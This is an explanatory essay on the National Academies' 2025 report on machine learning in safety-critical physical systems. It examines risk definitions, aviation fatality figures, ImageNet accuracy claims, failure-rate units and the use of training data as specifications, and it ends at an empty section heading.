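# The National Academies' research agenda for machine learning in safety-critical systems

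## What did the National Academies study, and what does safety mean in it?

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is a committee report on the use of machine learning in systems that can physically hurt people, such as self-driving cars, medical robots and power grids. In machine learning, engineers collect examples and an algorithm adjusts a program until its outputs fit them, so the engineers don't have to write out the program's rules. When part of a larger system is made this way, it is called a learned component. The committee holds that learned components are less reliable than safety engineers expect, and that existing machine learning methods alone cannot make them reliable enough. The report's main finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which the two groups will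 have to reconcile. To that end, it names ten gaps in research.

The National Academies advise the United States on science, engineering and medicine. They are private and nongovernmental, though an Act of Congress created the oldest of them, the National Academy of Sciences, in 1863. Their Computer Science and Telecommunications Board ran the study, and they released the report on 22 October 2025. The committee describes its work as a snapshot of knowledge and practice at the end of 2024, so the report was almost ten months behind a fast-moving field when it came out.

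### The study and its limits

Open Philanthropy, a foundation, supported the work with a $309,441 grant under its focus on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. According to the National Academy of Engineering, staff and board members for such studies work with the sponsor to settle the questions in a "statement of task" before a committee is chosen, and the executive committee of a governing board must approve the text. After that, the committee and the Academies are responsible for the content.

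The result is a consensus study report. A committee of experts agrees on a text, outside reviewers criticise a draft in confidence, and the National Academies adopt the final version as their own position. The Academies ask reviewers whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the report addresses its assigned task, but not whether they agree with the findings. The reviewers do not see the final draft. "Consensus" therefore means agreement among the committee members, not necessarily across the field.

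George Pappas, of the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the committee. Ten members stayed until the end, and an eleventh, Werner Damm of the University of Oldenburg, resigned in July 2024. Eight of the ten list university affiliations, and the other two come from IBM and Microsoft. None lists a carmaker, aircraft manufacturer, medical device maker or regulator as an employer, but industry researchers, automation experts and safety professionals briefed the committee.

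The National Academies' statement of task gave the committee eight questions, most of them about "trustworthiness". The Academies asked what its core principles are in safety-critical systems and how they must change to accommodate machine learning. They also asked which existing metrics carry over, what it would mean for a system that relies on a learned model to be correct, how engineers should test such a system, and what assurance they can have when the model is opaque. The remaining questions concern robustness, new formalisms, monitoring in operation, research investment and the cost of failures. The committee answered mostly in terms of safety, which is narrower than trustworthiness and easier to define.

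The task also ruled out recommendations. The committee could offer findings and conclusions and identify research worth doing, but it could not tell an agency or a company what to do. It made no formal recommendations, though it comes close to making one in its first chapter. There it recalls how US funding agencies made combining computing with physical machinery a national priority early this century, and then declares that "it is time to launch a similarly bold effort" for AI in the physical world.

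The agenda is meant mainly for researchers in industry and academia, but the committee hopes its findings will also be useful to governments, standards bodies, companies and public interest groups. The National Academies state explicitly that they do not advocate broad public trust in safety-critical systems with learned components.

The committee focuses on physical harm from cyber-physical systems, in which computing senses and controls a physical process. Examples include a car that misperceives a pedestrian and hits him, and a factory robot that mistakes a worker for an object to be moved. Both examples come from *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), the Academies' account of a webinar at which Pappas and two colleagues presented the report. Chatbots and other purely software systems fall outside the study's focus, though the committee acknowledges that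 their failure or misuse can also do harm.

The report also sets aside the wider debate called "AI safety", in which it includes concerns about trustworthiness, privacy, security, fairness, economic inequality and ethics. The committee thinks these concerns need urgent attention but are outside the scope of its study. The list doesn't include people losing control of very capable AI systems, which is a little surprising because a funder of work on advanced AI paid for the study.

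The preface lists two more exclusions, cybersecurity and the role of humans, who may be passengers, pilots, bystanders or developers who made a bad decision years earlier. The National Academies acknowledge that both affect safety and say that each needs its own study. The first chapter still touches on both, with a passage on human controllers who lose track of the situation and another on images that an attacker has altered so that a classifier mistakes a school bus for an ostrich.

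### Harm, risk and the risk that people accept

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. Aircraft and reactors qualify, and the National Academies also include anti-lock brakes, ventilators, radiation therapy machines, traffic lights, gas pipeline controls and the emergency telephone network.

The committee takes its vocabulary, with some adaptation, from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the international standards organisations publish for people who write safety standards. *Harm* is physical injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. *Safety risk* is a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. The committee does not commit itself to a formula, but the simplest choice is to multiply:

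risk = frequency × severity

Suppose a chemical plant has an accident once in 10,000 years that kills 1,000 people, and a type of factory press kills one worker every ten years. Each causes 0.1 expected deaths a year. A society might still accept one and refuse the other, and it can't decide which by multiplying the probability of an accident by the number of deaths.

The committee therefore needs a further term, *tolerable risk*, which means the level of risk that is socially acceptable in a given context. It considers a system safe when the system's risk is below that level. The level has to come from a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, because engineers can't calculate it from physics. It also changes with circumstances. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service, and aviation exists because the Wright brothers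 accepted risks that no airline passenger would accept now. A society has to weigh the harm people would suffer if the level were too high against the inventions it would lose if the level were too low.

The committee calls it a misconception that systems are either safe or unsafe. This is slightly at odds with its own definition, which gives a yes-or-no answer once someone has set the threshold. The committee seems to mean that the underlying quantity is continuous and never reaches zero, and that the threshold is a social choice people can revise. Someone can accept all of this and still say that a particular system is not safe enough for a particular use.

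### What 25,000 years of flying means

To show what safety engineering has achieved, the National Academies cite commercial aviation. They put the 2022 fatality risk for jet aircraft at 0.11 per million sectors (a sector is one flight, from take-off to landing) and translate this into a person flying every day for approximately 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The conversion is easy to check:

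1,000,000 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 9.1 million flights

9.1 million ÷ 365 ≈ 24,900 years

The figure comes from IATA (2023), the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines. IATA gives 25,214 years, presumably from a less rounded rate.

The arithmetic is right, but the description needs two corrections. First, the value of 0.11 covers both jets and turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines). IATA's *2022 Full Year Accident Update* (2023) gives a risk of 0.03 for jets alone and 0.73 for turboprops, which made about a tenth of the year's flights and had four of its five fatal accidents. The committee therefore overstated the risk for jets by a factor of more than three.

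The second correction is that IATA's fatality risk weights each accident by the fraction of the people on board who died, so it differs from the rate of fatal accidents. A crash that kills a quarter of those aboard counts as 0.25. IATA adds up these fractions and divides by the number of flights. In 2022 there were five fatal accidents in 32.2 million flights, and a risk of 0.11 per million flights means that their fractions added up to about 3.5. The 25,000 years are therefore the average wait for the equivalent of a crash with no survivors. The average wait for an accident in which anyone dies is shorter, about 17,600 years on the same data.

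IATA appears to have made the same mistake. IATA (2022) gave a figure of 10,078 years for a 2021 fatality risk of 0.23, but a risk of 0.23 yields about 11,900 years. The 10,078 figure fits the 2021 fatal accident rate of 0.27.

A single year is also weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry. IATA (2026) reports a risk of 0.06 for 2024 and 0.17 for 2025, and two crashes account for over 77 per cent of the deaths on board in 2025. The table below lists these values, with the years of daily flying calculated from the rounded rates.

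| Flights | Fatality risk per million flights | Years of daily flying |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2022 | 0.11 | about 25,000 |
| Jets only, 2022 | 0.03 | about 91,000 |
| Turboprops only, 2022 | 0.73 | about 3,750 |
| All, 2024 | 0.06 | about 45,700 |
| All, 2025 | 0.17 | about 16,100 |
| All, average 2021–2025 | 0.12 | about 22,800 |

The five-year average is close to the committee's figure, so its point about aviation stands. But the average hides large differences between regions. In 2022, the risk was 2.66 per million flights for African operators and zero for European and North American operators.

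Comparing these rates with software failure rates requires caution, because they measure outcomes for passengers across a whole system, including pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance crews and a great deal of duplicated equipment, rather than the failure rate of any one part. They also reflect the level of safety aviation achieved, which may be better or worse than what the public would tolerate.

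### From hazards to a safety case

Safety engineers begin with hazard analysis. They try to identify every harm the system could cause, estimate how severe and how probable each one is, combine the two into a risk, and change the design until that risk is tolerable.

A hypothetical car brakes by itself for pedestrians, using a camera and a program that finds people in the picture. One hazard is that the car fails to brake for a person in the road. Another is that it brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind runs into it. A safeguard can make the harmful event rarer, as with a radar that still works in the dark, or less severe, as with a lower speed limit for the whole vehicle. Engineers then divide the allowed rate of dangerous failures among the subsystems. If the braking function may fail dangerously once in ten million hours, for example, the combined rate for the camera, the computer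 and the brakes must stay within that limit.

In many industries, engineers express such targets as a safety integrity level, or SIL, a grade from 1 to 4 that limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights at a junction could need SIL 1. The flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which a computer converts the pilot's stick movements into commands for the control surfaces, would need SIL 4. A higher grade typically means more redundancy, more rigorous testing, and tighter limits on the system's design and operation.

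The traditional order of work is the V-model, named for the shape of its diagram. Engineers work down the left arm, writing requirements for the whole system, then a design, then specifications for each component. They build at the bottom and test up the right arm, where each level of testing matches the level of specification opposite. For the braking car, the top requirement might be to stop from 50 km/h for any adult who steps out 30 metres ahead. The engineers then derive a requirement for the pedestrian detector, such as reporting the person within half a second, because the car covers about seven metres in that time. They test the detector against this limit, then the detector, computer and brakes together, and finally the complete car on a track with a dummy.

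An error in the requirements costs far more to fix if it is found only during testing, which is the main reason for spending so much effort on the left arm. Newer practice is more iterative. In the DevOps model, development and operation form a loop, and engineers keep improving the system after release. In either approach, engineers can test against a specification only if someone was able to write it.

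Finally, the developer has to convince someone else that the system is safe. In many industries, developers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. For the braking car, the top-level claim might be that the remaining risk to pedestrians is tolerable on lit city streets at up to 50 km/h. The developer would support that claim with a list of hazards, the safeguard for each, test results, and calculations of how often parts fail. As the committee points out, this approach succeeds only if the system keeps working in surroundings similar to those its designers considered. The safety case for city streets would not cover the same car on an unlit country road, even if the car had a good record in town.

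### When something breaks, and when nothing does

All this grew up around the idea that harm happens when some part fails. A cable may work loose, a memory chip may corrupt a number, or a programmer may leave a bug in the code. *Functional safety* is the discipline that deals with such faults. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic safety systems of all kinds, and the counterpart for road vehicles is ISO 26262. Engineers who follow these standards look systematically for possible faults and design the system so that a fault does not lead to harm.

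The braking car can also hit someone when its hardware is sound and its code runs as intended. For example, its detector may fail to recognise a pedestrian who is pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags in low sun. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, addresses this problem under the name *safety of the intended functionality*. It covers systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities, as well as foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying on a driver-assistance feature to drive the car unsupervised.

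The National Academies present the two approaches as complementary, and a car needs both. The distinction matters for learned components because most of their characteristic errors occur without any part breaking. An investigator who takes apart a detector that missed a pedestrian may find nothing to repair. The usual remedies for faults do not obviously help either, because a second copy of the same detector, given the same image, will miss the same person. The committee adds that many current safety standards do not directly consider machine learning.

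### How a pedestrian detector learns

The detector in the car is probably a deep neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the *parameters*. Engineers have people label each image in a large set as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". These labelled images are the *training data*, and learning from labelled examples is called *supervised learning*. For each image, the network outputs a probability that a person is present, and a *loss function* expresses the error as a number. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If a person is there, an output of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and an output of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.

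*Training* means changing the parameters, in many small steps, so that the average loss over all the images goes down:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope of the average loss

The slope gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm steps the opposite way. It repeats this until the loss stops improving, and the loss is rarely zero at that point. Because the loss is an average, one badly missed pedestrian in a set of a million images adds about three millionths to it.

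A low loss on the training images could mean that the network has merely fitted those images. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled images, the *test data*, and measure the error on them after training. If the detector gets 300 of 10,000 test images wrong, its estimated error rate is 3 per cent. This estimate is reliable only for new images that resemble the test images.

*Reinforcement learning* trains software with rewards instead of labels. Suppose engineers want software that decides when to brake. They let it drive in a simulator and give it a positive reward for progress, a negative reward for harsh braking, and a much larger negative reward for a collision. The algorithm learns a *policy*, a rule that maps each situation to an action, by trial and error. It searches for the policy that yields the greatest total reward over time. Poorly chosen rewards will lead the software to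 drive badly.

Instead of training from scratch, many developers now start from a *foundation model*, a very large network already trained on Internet-scale text or images. Much of this training needs no human labels, because the network learns to predict one part of a sentence or picture from the rest. The developers then train it further on their own task, with labels or rewards. The result may be a pedestrian detector whose training data include billions of items that nobody on the project has looked at.

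## Why is machine learning hard to fit into safety engineering?

A machine learning researcher would judge the pedestrian detector by how often it is right on a large set of test images. A safety engineer would want to know which people it misses, in what conditions, and how to find that out in advance. The National Academies see this difference between the two communities as the fundamental challenge, and they name five properties of learned components that make it hard to overcome. They write that image classifiers are right 97.0 per cent of the time, while safety-critical systems need an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The five properties are real, but these figures need a good deal of correction.

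### Two ways of working

Safety engineers usually narrow a system's conditions of use until they have evidence for all of them. In the webinar Frueh describes, Pappas, the committee's chair, said that machine learning researchers instead aim for a model that generalises across all environments. Thomas Dietterich, a committee member from Oregon State University, added that researchers have mostly cared about average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case.

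An average can hide a lot. Suppose one test image in ten shows a night scene, and the detector is right on 99 per cent of the daytime images and 79 per cent of the night ones:

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 79% = 97%

An engineer who has to argue that the car is safe at night would need to use the detector's error rate at night, which is one in five, rather than the overall rate of 3 per cent that a researcher would use to compare detectors.

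According to the National Academies, machine learning researchers mostly evaluate a model on its own, usually for accuracy on one task. They work with data that has already been collected, and traditional theory assumes that its statistical properties never change. Safety standards, by contrast, require components that are accurate and that engineers can interpret and trace.

British safety engineers have described much the same gap. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, convened a working group that included former inspectors from the UK's nuclear and workplace safety regulators. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the group explains that developers build AI with techniques very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend. Developers therefore can't show compliance in the usual way and have to make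 another kind of safety argument, for which there are no generally agreed norms.

The IET group also notes that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system operates deterministically. A trained network is normally deterministic in the sense that it gives the same output every time it receives the same image, but engineers have no way to predict its output for an image that nobody has tried.

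The National Academies also claim that machine learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, and that they hardly interact with safety engineers. They offer no survey or count of joint publications in support. Some of their own material suggests otherwise, such as a programme on assuring autonomous systems at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and a series of competitions in proving properties of neural networks. The case for a divide in methods and standards is stronger, because readers can check it against the standards and the papers.

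### The five properties

Learned components are statistical, and some error nearly always remains after training. Mathematicians have proved limits on the expected error on new images, but the National Academies point out that the proofs rest on assumptions that fail in practice. Some errors come from the scene, such as a distant figure in fog. Others come from labelling, when people draw a box badly or forget one. Because the loss is an average, training favours common cases over rare ones.

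It is also hard to say what the training data cover. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of three million numbers, and two photographs of the same pedestrian, taken a second apart, can differ in nearly all of them. Every image is therefore far from every other, and an engineer can't simply draw a boundary around the training images and check whether a new one falls inside. The problem is worse when projects reuse data collected for another purpose, as many do, because nobody decided which conditions the data should include. It is most severe for foundation models, whose scope is much broader than that of earlier models and much less clearly defined.

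A third difficulty is recognising novel inputs, meaning kinds of input that were absent from the training data. Novelty detectors typically score how familiar an image looks and raise an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) paired 30 image classifiers with 21 such detectors. With each threshold set so that the detector accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, the best combination still accepted 64.4 per cent of novel ones. First training the models on a larger collection of images helped a little, by an average of 4.7 percentage points across seven matched pairs.

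This is probably a hard test, because the novel images come from the same standard set as the familiar ones and are likely to resemble them. A detector might do far better with something more obviously new, such as a horse on a motorway. But the hard cases matter, because new things on the road often look like familiar ones. A person riding an electric scooter, for example, looks rather like a pedestrian.

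Large networks are also opaque. Someone reviewing conventional braking software can find the line that deals with stationary objects and check whether it is wrong. In a network, the corresponding behaviour depends on millions of parameters. Researchers can tell that the network extracts useful features from an image, but they struggle to say how it defines those features or where they stop applying, so engineers can't inspect the network for gaps in what it has learned.

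The last property is sensitivity to adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a large error. The National Academies attribute it to the sheer number of pixels, and a toy classifier shows how this works. Suppose it multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, too little for anyone to notice, and always in the direction that raises the score:

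150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15

This could easily move a picture from one category to another. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the score by only about 0.04, which is 0.0001 times the square root of 150,000. Deep networks are more complicated, but they have the same weakness. According to the National Academies, by the end of 2024 researchers had not raised accuracy under attack much above 70 per cent on RobustBench, a standard test.

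Based on the arithmetic, this property probably matters more for security, which the committee set aside, than for ordinary use, because rain or dirt on a lens is very unlikely to change every pixel in exactly the harmful direction.

Researchers could improve some of this by planning their data collection around the conditions of use and reporting accuracy at night separately. But a change of culture would not make a figure in fog less ambiguous or a list of three million numbers easier to put a boundary around. Read alone, the main finding overstates how much of the problem is a disagreement between professions.

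### 97 per cent of what?

The 97.0 per cent is a score on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers use to compare image classifiers. The National Academies attribute it to "today's best-performing computer vision algorithm" and cite Tan and Le's *EfficientNet* (2019), which describes a family of Google networks.

Tan and Le give two accuracy scores for their largest network, which assigns a probability to every category for each photograph. *Top-1* accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the most probable category matches the label. *Top-5* accuracy counts it as correct if the label is among the five most probable categories. The network scored 84.3 per cent on top-1 and 97.0 per cent on top-5. The committee's figure is the top-5 score, which allows the network five guesses per picture.

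Allowing a model five guesses makes some sense for ImageNet, because roughly a fifth of its pictures show more than one kind of object and the original label names only one, but it suits a car less well, because the car has to decide whether to brake. A detector that ranks "pedestrian" fourth, behind a lamp post, a mailbox and a traffic cone, has missed the pedestrian, even though five-guess scoring would count its answer as correct.

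The same thing seems to have happened in the second chapter, where the National Academies write that deep learning cut the ImageNet error rate from 26 per cent to less than 3 per cent. They don't name the measure, but it is almost certainly not top-1 error, because Tan and Le list the winner of the 2017 ImageNet competition at 82.7 per cent top-1 accuracy, an error rate of 17.3 per cent.

The figure was also out of date. In OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a ranking compiled from published papers, the best top-1 score is 91.0 per cent, which a model called CoCa reached in 2022. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), another compilation, still ranked CoCa first in May 2026. The highest top-5 score in the OpenCodePapers ranking is 99.02 per cent, from Florence, a 2021 model.

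| Model | Year | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | 2019 | 84.3% | 97.0% |
| Florence | 2021 | 90.05% | 99.02% |
| CoCa | 2022 | 91.0% | not listed |
| X-Ray Image EViT-2b | 2026 | 89.3% | 97.37% |

The 2026 result comes from *Xray-Visual Models*, which claimed a record for *linear probing*. Linear probing leaves a trained network unchanged and fits only a simple final layer to the new task, so the score isn't directly comparable with CoCa's.

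On a like-for-like comparison, the best classifier gets about 9 per cent of ImageNet wrong, three times the error rate that the committee used. Some of those errors may be in the labels, however. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) describes known labelling flaws in ImageNet and adds that most of its test pictures show a single object in the middle of the frame, which is simpler than much of the real world. The labelling flaws may therefore make the measured error rate too high, while the simple pictures may make it lower than it would be in practice. The benchmark also gives confusing two breeds of terrier the same weight as any other mistake.

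The other side of the comparison has small errors too. An error rate of 10⁻⁹ means being right 99.9999999 per cent of the time, which has nine nines. The National Academies give this figure correctly in the Summary, but in Chapter 1 they write ten nines, which would be 10⁻¹⁰, and compare that with 95 per cent instead of 97. They also attribute the rate in Chapter 1 to IEC 61508-3, the software part of the basic functional safety standard, but the footnote cites a 2012 paper on image classification.

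### Errors per image and failures per hour

A bigger problem is that the two numbers have different units. An ImageNet score measures errors per image. The committee gives no unit for its figure of 10⁻⁹, but in safety engineering such a figure normally means dangerous failures *per hour*.

To convert one into the other, an engineer has to know how errors on single images combine into a failure to brake. Suppose the braking car takes ten images a second and meets two pedestrians an hour. Its detector misses a person in 3 per cent of images, and the car hits someone only if the detector misses that person in ten images running. If the misses are independent of one another, as coin tosses are, the rate is minuscule:

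2 × 0.03¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per hour

If instead the detector recognises a given person in every image or in none, the rate is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 per hour, or one collision every 17 hours. A 3 per cent miss rate is compatible with both this collision rate and the one for independent errors. The true collision rate lies between the two, probably far from the one for independent errors, because a person in dark clothes looks much the same a tenth of a second later.

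The targets themselves vary by sector and count different things.

| Setting | What the rate counts | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft | Each failure condition that could be catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | Dangerous failures of one safety function in frequent or continuous use | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| ISO 26262, strictest grade | Random hardware failures that violate a safety goal | below 10⁻⁸ |
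| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | Dangerous failures of one safety function in frequent or continuous use | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| US roads, 2024 | Deaths from all causes, per vehicle | about 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The aircraft target comes from working backwards. Aviation regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to failures in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and shared the allowance equally:

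10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

So even in aviation, 10⁻⁹ is the limit for one type of failure, and the limit for the whole aircraft is higher. This is at the strict end of the range of safety requirements, although the National Academies call it "a common baseline". Traffic lights, the committee's example of SIL 1, may fail dangerously 1,000 to 10,000 times as often.

IEC 61508 has a second scale for safety functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown that a plant needs less than once a year. This scale measures failures per demand, and SIL 4 means failing between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Pedestrian braking is needed too often to qualify. But because the standard expresses its strictest grade as 10⁻⁹ per hour on one scale and 10⁻⁵ per demand on the other, an exponent means very little without its unit.

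For road vehicles, a useful comparison is what people put up with now. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. Assuming an average speed of 35 miles per hour, this gives:

1.2 ÷ 100,000,000 × 35 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

That is one death in roughly 2.4 million hours of driving. A car that killed someone once in a billion hours would be about 400 times safer than present traffic. The road figure includes drunk drivers and passengers without seat belts, and the public may well demand that a machine be safer than a person, so that figure is not a target. But a self-driving car could save many lives even if its death rate were far above 10⁻⁹ per hour.

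Engineers of conventional software don't measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ either, because testing alone would take far more hours than anyone has. Hardware wears out more or less at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate from records, but a software bug produces the same wrong result every time it gets the input that triggers it. IEC 61508 and the aviation software standard DO-178C therefore prescribe how carefully engineers must specify, write and check the code, with stricter demands for more critical functions. In effect, the committee compared a measured error rate with a target that software engineers argue they have met because of how they developed the code.

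The evidence supports more modest conclusions than a ratio of thirty million to one. Classifiers get single images wrong often enough that a car's decision to brake shouldn't depend on one image from one camera. Developers of learned components also can't argue for safety the way software engineers do, because they have no code that a reviewer can check line by line against a specification. The committee may well be right in its stronger claim that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap, but an ImageNet score can't establish it. That would require measuring how often a detector keeps missing the same person in the conditions where people will use the car.

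### When every part works as designed

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would object to the comparison even if the units were corrected. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that safety and reliability are different properties, and that interactions between parts can cause accidents even when every part does what its designers specified.

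NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 without any part breaking. The lander's legs unfolded during the descent, as planned, and the jolt made their sensors briefly signal a touchdown. The software was supposed to shut down the engines at touchdown, so it most likely shut them down about 40 metres up. The engineers had not allowed for how the unfolding legs would affect the software's input.

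The same can happen with a perfect pedestrian detector. Suppose the detector is specified to report people in the road, and the braking software is specified to brake for whatever the detector reports. Neither specification covers a child on the kerb who is about to run out, so both parts can meet their specifications every time and the car can still hit the child. A system can also be safe with an unreliable part, if its design prevents that part's errors from causing harm. On Leveson's view, then, a detector's failure rate of 10⁻⁹ or accuracy of 97 per cent would not by itself determine whether the car is safe.

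The National Academies cite Leveson's book only in a footnote, to a sentence about devising a safeguard for each hazard, and do not discuss her objection. But they partly answer it in the Summary, where they stress that learned models are "only components of an overall system" and criticise researchers for studying them in isolation. They want safety engineers to design systems that reach the required failure rate even though the learned parts cannot, for example by adding radar or a mechanism that detects faults.

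This answers half of the objection. Under this approach, an unreliable part need not make a system unsafe, but the remedy is still mostly to guard against the part's errors, and the lander's parts made no errors. The National Academies also conclude that developers must redesign learned components to keep "verified levels of accuracy" in all the conditions they are meant for. This requires more reliable parts, which fits poorly with the committee's view that such parts will never be perfect.

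Machine learning poses a different problem for Leveson's approach. To find a dangerous interaction, an analyst needs to know how each part responds to the others. Investigators could compare the behaviour of the lander's engine software with its written requirements. If a learned detector ignores the child on the kerb, investigators may have only the training images, which may not be enough to tell whether the detector worked as designed.

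## What replaces a written specification when a component is learned from data?

The National Academies treat a learned component's training examples as its specification, so engineers should plan the data as carefully as they would write a requirement. This is sensible, but the data replace only part of a written specification. If the component detects people in the road, for example, engineers can check its images only for conditions that someone thought to list, and the network can score well on those images for reasons unrelated to the people in them.

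### Why nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

A reader can understand "Report every person in the road," but a programmer would need a rule that takes three million pixel values and decides whether they show a person. "An upright shape with two legs" excludes a man in a wheelchair and a woman standing half behind a van, and it would include a statue. Each correction to the rule needs further corrections. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, cite evidence that rules capture everyday human categories only partly and that examples have to supply the rest. This is why developers turn to machine learning.

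Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the software checking methods recommended by ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, would still apply to a learned component, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of both the verification and the testing methods remain. With a specification but an opaque network, 97 per cent of the testing methods remain but only 26 per cent of the verification methods, many of which require someone to understand the program. A pedestrian detector both lacks a specification and is opaque. The scores are rough because they depend on a judgement about which methods apply.

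The National Academies write that "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". Taken literally, that would be a poor specification. A network that had memorised every label would meet it but might still miss a pedestrian in a new image, and any wrong label would count as correct. Salay and Czarnecki similarly object that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set is necessarily incomplete and may not even be representative. Training also doesn't count as a check, because it makes the network fit those examples anyway.

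In their formal finding, which is more careful, the Academies ask engineers to specify how much data a component needs and the dimensions along which the data must vary. A reviewer can read such a document and disagree with it, which is most of what a specification is for. The approach still assumes, as the Academies acknowledge, that an input between training examples should get an answer between theirs. If the detector finds a woman at 20 metres and at 30, it should find her at 25. This smoothness assumption is plausible for distance, but it is much less clear what "between" means for a raincoat and a bin bag.

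### Five kinds of component

The National Academies distinguish five types of learned component, each with its own data. The *operational design domain* is the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which designers intend a system to work. The Academies call the conditions that the training data cover the *operational domain*, which ideally matches the operational design domain.

| Component | Its job in the braking car | Data it needs |
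|---|---|---|
| Supervised prediction | Find people in the image | Labelled images that vary along every specified dimension |
| Novelty detection | Flag a kind of object absent from training | Familiar examples, plus unfamiliar ones held back for testing |
| Operational-domain detection | Notice that the car has left the conditions it was trained for | Examples from inside the domain and from every way of leaving it |
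| Reinforcement learning | Decide when and how hard to brake | Recorded or simulated drives |
| User modelling | Estimate what the driver thinks the car is doing | Recordings of people using the system, labelled with what they knew |

Only the first row is close to ordinary practice. Specifying data for a novelty detector is paradoxical, because once engineers have collected a novel object, they will usually want to train on it, which makes it no longer novel. For operational-domain detection, the Academies want designers to "surround" the domain with examples. The detector for a car meant for daylight would need images of dusk, tunnels and gathering fog, and engineers would have to choose how many false alarms to accept to catch nearly every departure from the domain.

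Reinforcement learning usually starts with recordings of people driving the car well. Early versions of the software then drive it to collect more varied data, preferably in a simulator or on a test range. User modelling is harder still, because researchers can't observe a user's beliefs directly. They may ask volunteers to think aloud while using an "automatic" system that a hidden person is operating. Annotators then guess what the volunteer knew at each moment and label the recordings accordingly, so the data set can hardly serve as a firm specification.

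### From conditions of use to a set of images

For the pedestrian detector, engineers would start from the operational design domain, such as city streets at up to 50 km/h, and list what can vary within it. These factors might include light, weather, distance, clothing, posture, and how much of the person is visible. They would then divide each factor into a few categories, such as five bands of distance.

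The engineers next need to estimate how much data to collect. The National Academies suggest collecting a small set first, training on it, and plotting a *learning curve*, which shows how accuracy rises with the amount of data. Suppose the detector misses 12 per cent of people after training on 10,000 images and 6 per cent after 40,000. If the miss rate keeps halving whenever the data quadruple, it will reach 3 per cent at 160,000 images and 0.1 per cent at 144 million. At some point, adding a radar is cheaper than collecting more images. The Academies treat the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the car.

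The mix of images matters as well as the total. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a procedure for aircraft. For each condition, engineers look for its expected distribution in real-world records, then in simulations, then in physical assumptions, and finally in expert judgement. If all of these fail, they flag the condition as undefined. They then compare the data with the target using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two match:

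divergence = sum of [target share × log(target share ÷ actual share)]

Suppose a tenth of the braking car's driving is at night, but only 2 per cent of its images are:

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.98) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 0.08

The scale that Stefani and colleagues suggest rates anything from 0.05 to 0.15 as "good", so a data set with a fifth of the night images it should have would pass if the engineers gave a rationale. The researchers offer the scale only as guidance, and the European aviation regulator, whose requirements they are trying to meet, sets no number. Checking one condition at a time also can't show whether the set includes any children at night, so they then check combinations of conditions.

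Engineers can photograph common road conditions and use simulation or a generative model to produce images of dangerous ones. The people who label the images then need instructions on, for example, whether to count a cyclist or a reflection in a shop window. These instructions supply some of the missing specification in plain English, so a safety reviewer would do well to ask for the labelling manual along with the data.

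The National Academies want a separate testing team to write its own data requirements, and suggest that agreement between independent teams is a sign that the requirements are right. Agreement is weaker evidence if both teams overlooked the same requirement. In Research Gap 1, the National Academies call for better tools for every step from specifying data to collecting it.

### What coverage of pairs and triples saves and misses

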